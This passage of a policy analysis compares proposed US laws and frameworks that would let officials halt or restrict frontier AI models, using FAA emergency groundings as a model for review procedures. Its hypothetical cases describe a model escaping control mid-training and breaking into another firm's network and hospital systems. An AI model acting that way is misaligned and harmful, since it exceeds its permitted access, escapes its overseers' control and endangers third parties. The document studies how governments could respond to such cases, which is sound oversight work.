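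The Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, made its proposal after the Fable shutdown. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado argues that officials should have handled the jailbreak like an ordinary software flaw, by telling the company confidentially and setting a deadline for a fix. If that failed, they could block the specific behavior or limit the model to trusted users, and they would order a complete shutdown only for a credible risk of catastrophe. She also wants a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one for software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to everyone.

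Maldonado also proposes that Congress codify Trump's June order on voluntary review. This would make the process more stable, but it would not create a power to stop anything, because the order disclaims any such power.

The proposals differ most on what officials could stop and on who could overrule them.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | What they could stop | How long | Review |
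|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer did not take part | Release | Until developer complies | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use and release | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Department hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has happened | Running a model or giving access to it | No limit | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court |
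| Anthropic | An agency, perhaps through a court | Flawed evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Release and, in extreme cases, later use | Until corrected | Fast court review |
| Maldonado | Not specified | An ability not already available elsewhere | Access to hosted models | Set timelines | An appeal |

### How aviation emergency orders work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for a regulator, already has the kind of power these proposals describe. Under federal aviation law, the FAA administrator can issue an order immediately, with or without notice, after deciding that an air safety emergency requires it. The agency must then start a proceeding on the emergency at once.

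The FAA used this power on March 13, 2019, to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier. The order took effect immediately and had no expiry date. The FAA did not lift it until November 2020.

A pilot or airline that loses its certificate under an emergency order has a quicker remedy. It has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. If the board finds no emergency, the order stops applying during the appeal, which the board must decide within 60 days.

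The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, 48 hours and five days, but the company would send its petition to the department that issued the order. If the secretary did not answer in time, the petition would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

The FRONTIER Act provides for immediate effect, written reasons and automatic expiry, but not for quick outside review. The commerce secretary would hold the hearing or choose the person who did. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company argued that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A company that thought officials were punishing it for its speech might therefore have to wait more than a month for court review, whereas Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic after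 27 days.

Congress could fix this by adding the aviation rule to the FRONTIER Act. A small independent board, with security clearances and its own technical staff, would decide within five days whether the evidence showed an emergency. It would be difficult to find people who can judge a frontier model and do not depend on AI companies for their income, but easier before a crisis than during one.

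### Case 1 under the FRONTIER Act

In case 1, the secretary could serve a provisional order the morning after the model broke into another firm's network. The order could halt the training run and lock out all staff except 20 engineers investigating the escape. The government would not need to claim a chip shortage, as it would under the DPA, or find a foreign connection, as it would under IEEPA.

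Officials might learn of the escape from the developer, because the bill would require it to report a loss of control. The largest developers would also have to give an independent verifier ongoing access. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The developer could reasonably object that a model halfway through training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, and that breaking into one firm's network is not a $1 billion disaster. The government would have to show what the model could plausibly do next, for example by proving that the firm supplied software to hundreds of hospitals.

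Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on day 2. The secretary must decide by day 32 and then has seven days to issue a final order, or the provisional order lapses. A final order issued on day 39 would last until day 129, and the developer could not ask a court to examine the evidence until day 39. An aviation-style board would give the developer an outside decision by about day 7.

The developer might do better to fix the model. If the developer met the order's conditions on day 10 and applied to have the order lifted, the secretary would have to answer by day 24. Officials would want the original checkpoints to verify the repair, but section 8 does not expressly require a company to keep them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the weights and activity records, but the bill is less clear about halting a training run, and it excludes incidents during structured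 testing. The government would argue that the test ended when the model entered another firm's network.

If the weights were already public, as in case 3, an order could bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded a copy. Maldonado therefore thinks open-weight models should be evaluated before their release. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary block their release.

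### Could a president use it against a disfavored company?

An administration could use a dedicated power against a company it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, but would have to publish only final orders. Section 8 does not require the government to treat similar models alike, whereas Anthropic's framework would. The June order applied only to Anthropic.

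The best reply is that the lack of a dedicated power did not protect Anthropic. The government used an old law with uncertain limits and never had to defend its evidence in court. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to state its reasons and prove them at a hearing. This reply is convincing only if the new law replaces the improvised powers, so the exclusivity clause matters as much as the power to issue orders.

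Anthropic has suggested that an agency should not act on its own view of the danger. This would make it harder for officials to use the power to pursue a grudge, but it might also leave them waiting for an evaluator's report while a model was attacking hospitals. Quick outside review after the order is a better safeguard because it wouldn't delay the order.

Such a power could also benefit some AI companies over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation, arguing that the rules would suppress open-source competitors. Anthropic's framework would exempt most small developers, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual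 research spending. But a large developer of open-weight models would find it harder to pass the tests, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which is a real difference in risk.

### AI and the growth of presidential power

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives a more general reason for caution. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, but the damage was limited because emergencies were rare and temporary. He expects AI to change this by giving foreign attackers a constant supply of new weapons. In his example, an attack on the power grid or the banks is over in 48 hours, but the government never dismantles the surveillance it set up in response. The president's own AI systems might also come to decide what counts as a threat.

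A shutdown power could add to this problem. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a president could switch off a private company's model while agencies kept using a similar one. The secretary could also extend a shutdown well beyond the 90-day limit by repeatedly renewing the order, as presidents have done with the Iran emergency.

These are good reasons to limit the power, but refusing to create it would not stop the growth Rozenshtein describes, which he thinks existing law already permits. Congress could require its own approval for any shutdown longer than, say, six months. It could also require a person to sign the finding and explain it without relying on an AI system's unexplained conclusion.

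### Foreign models and hidden problems

Maldonado warns that users who lose an American model may move to Chinese or open-weight ones, which no American official can patch or switch off. Before the government restricts a hosted American model, she would require it to show that open-weight and foreign models don't already have the same ability. If they did, a shutdown would barely slow an attacker but would inconvenience honest users.

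That test is sensible for an order lasting months but dangerous on the first day, because comparing a new model with every competitor takes time and the results may be unclear. Congress could let officials act first and require the comparison before a final order. The test also makes less sense when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. A model that is breaking into hospital computer systems needs to be stopped even if a Chinese model could do the same.

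Maldonado also warns that companies may disclose fewer problems if disclosure leads to a shutdown. A developer that expects to lose $20 million a day has a reason to describe an escape as a minor bug, or not to run the test that would reveal it.

Compulsory reporting would help with the first temptation. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, though a shutdown would cost the developer much more. Employees may be a better source of information, and Anthropic's framework would protect those who report dangers to the government. The second temptation is harder to deal with, because a test that was never run has no result to report. Independent verifiers could run the missing tests, but the FRONTIER Act would require them only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so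 a smaller company could train a dangerous model without one.
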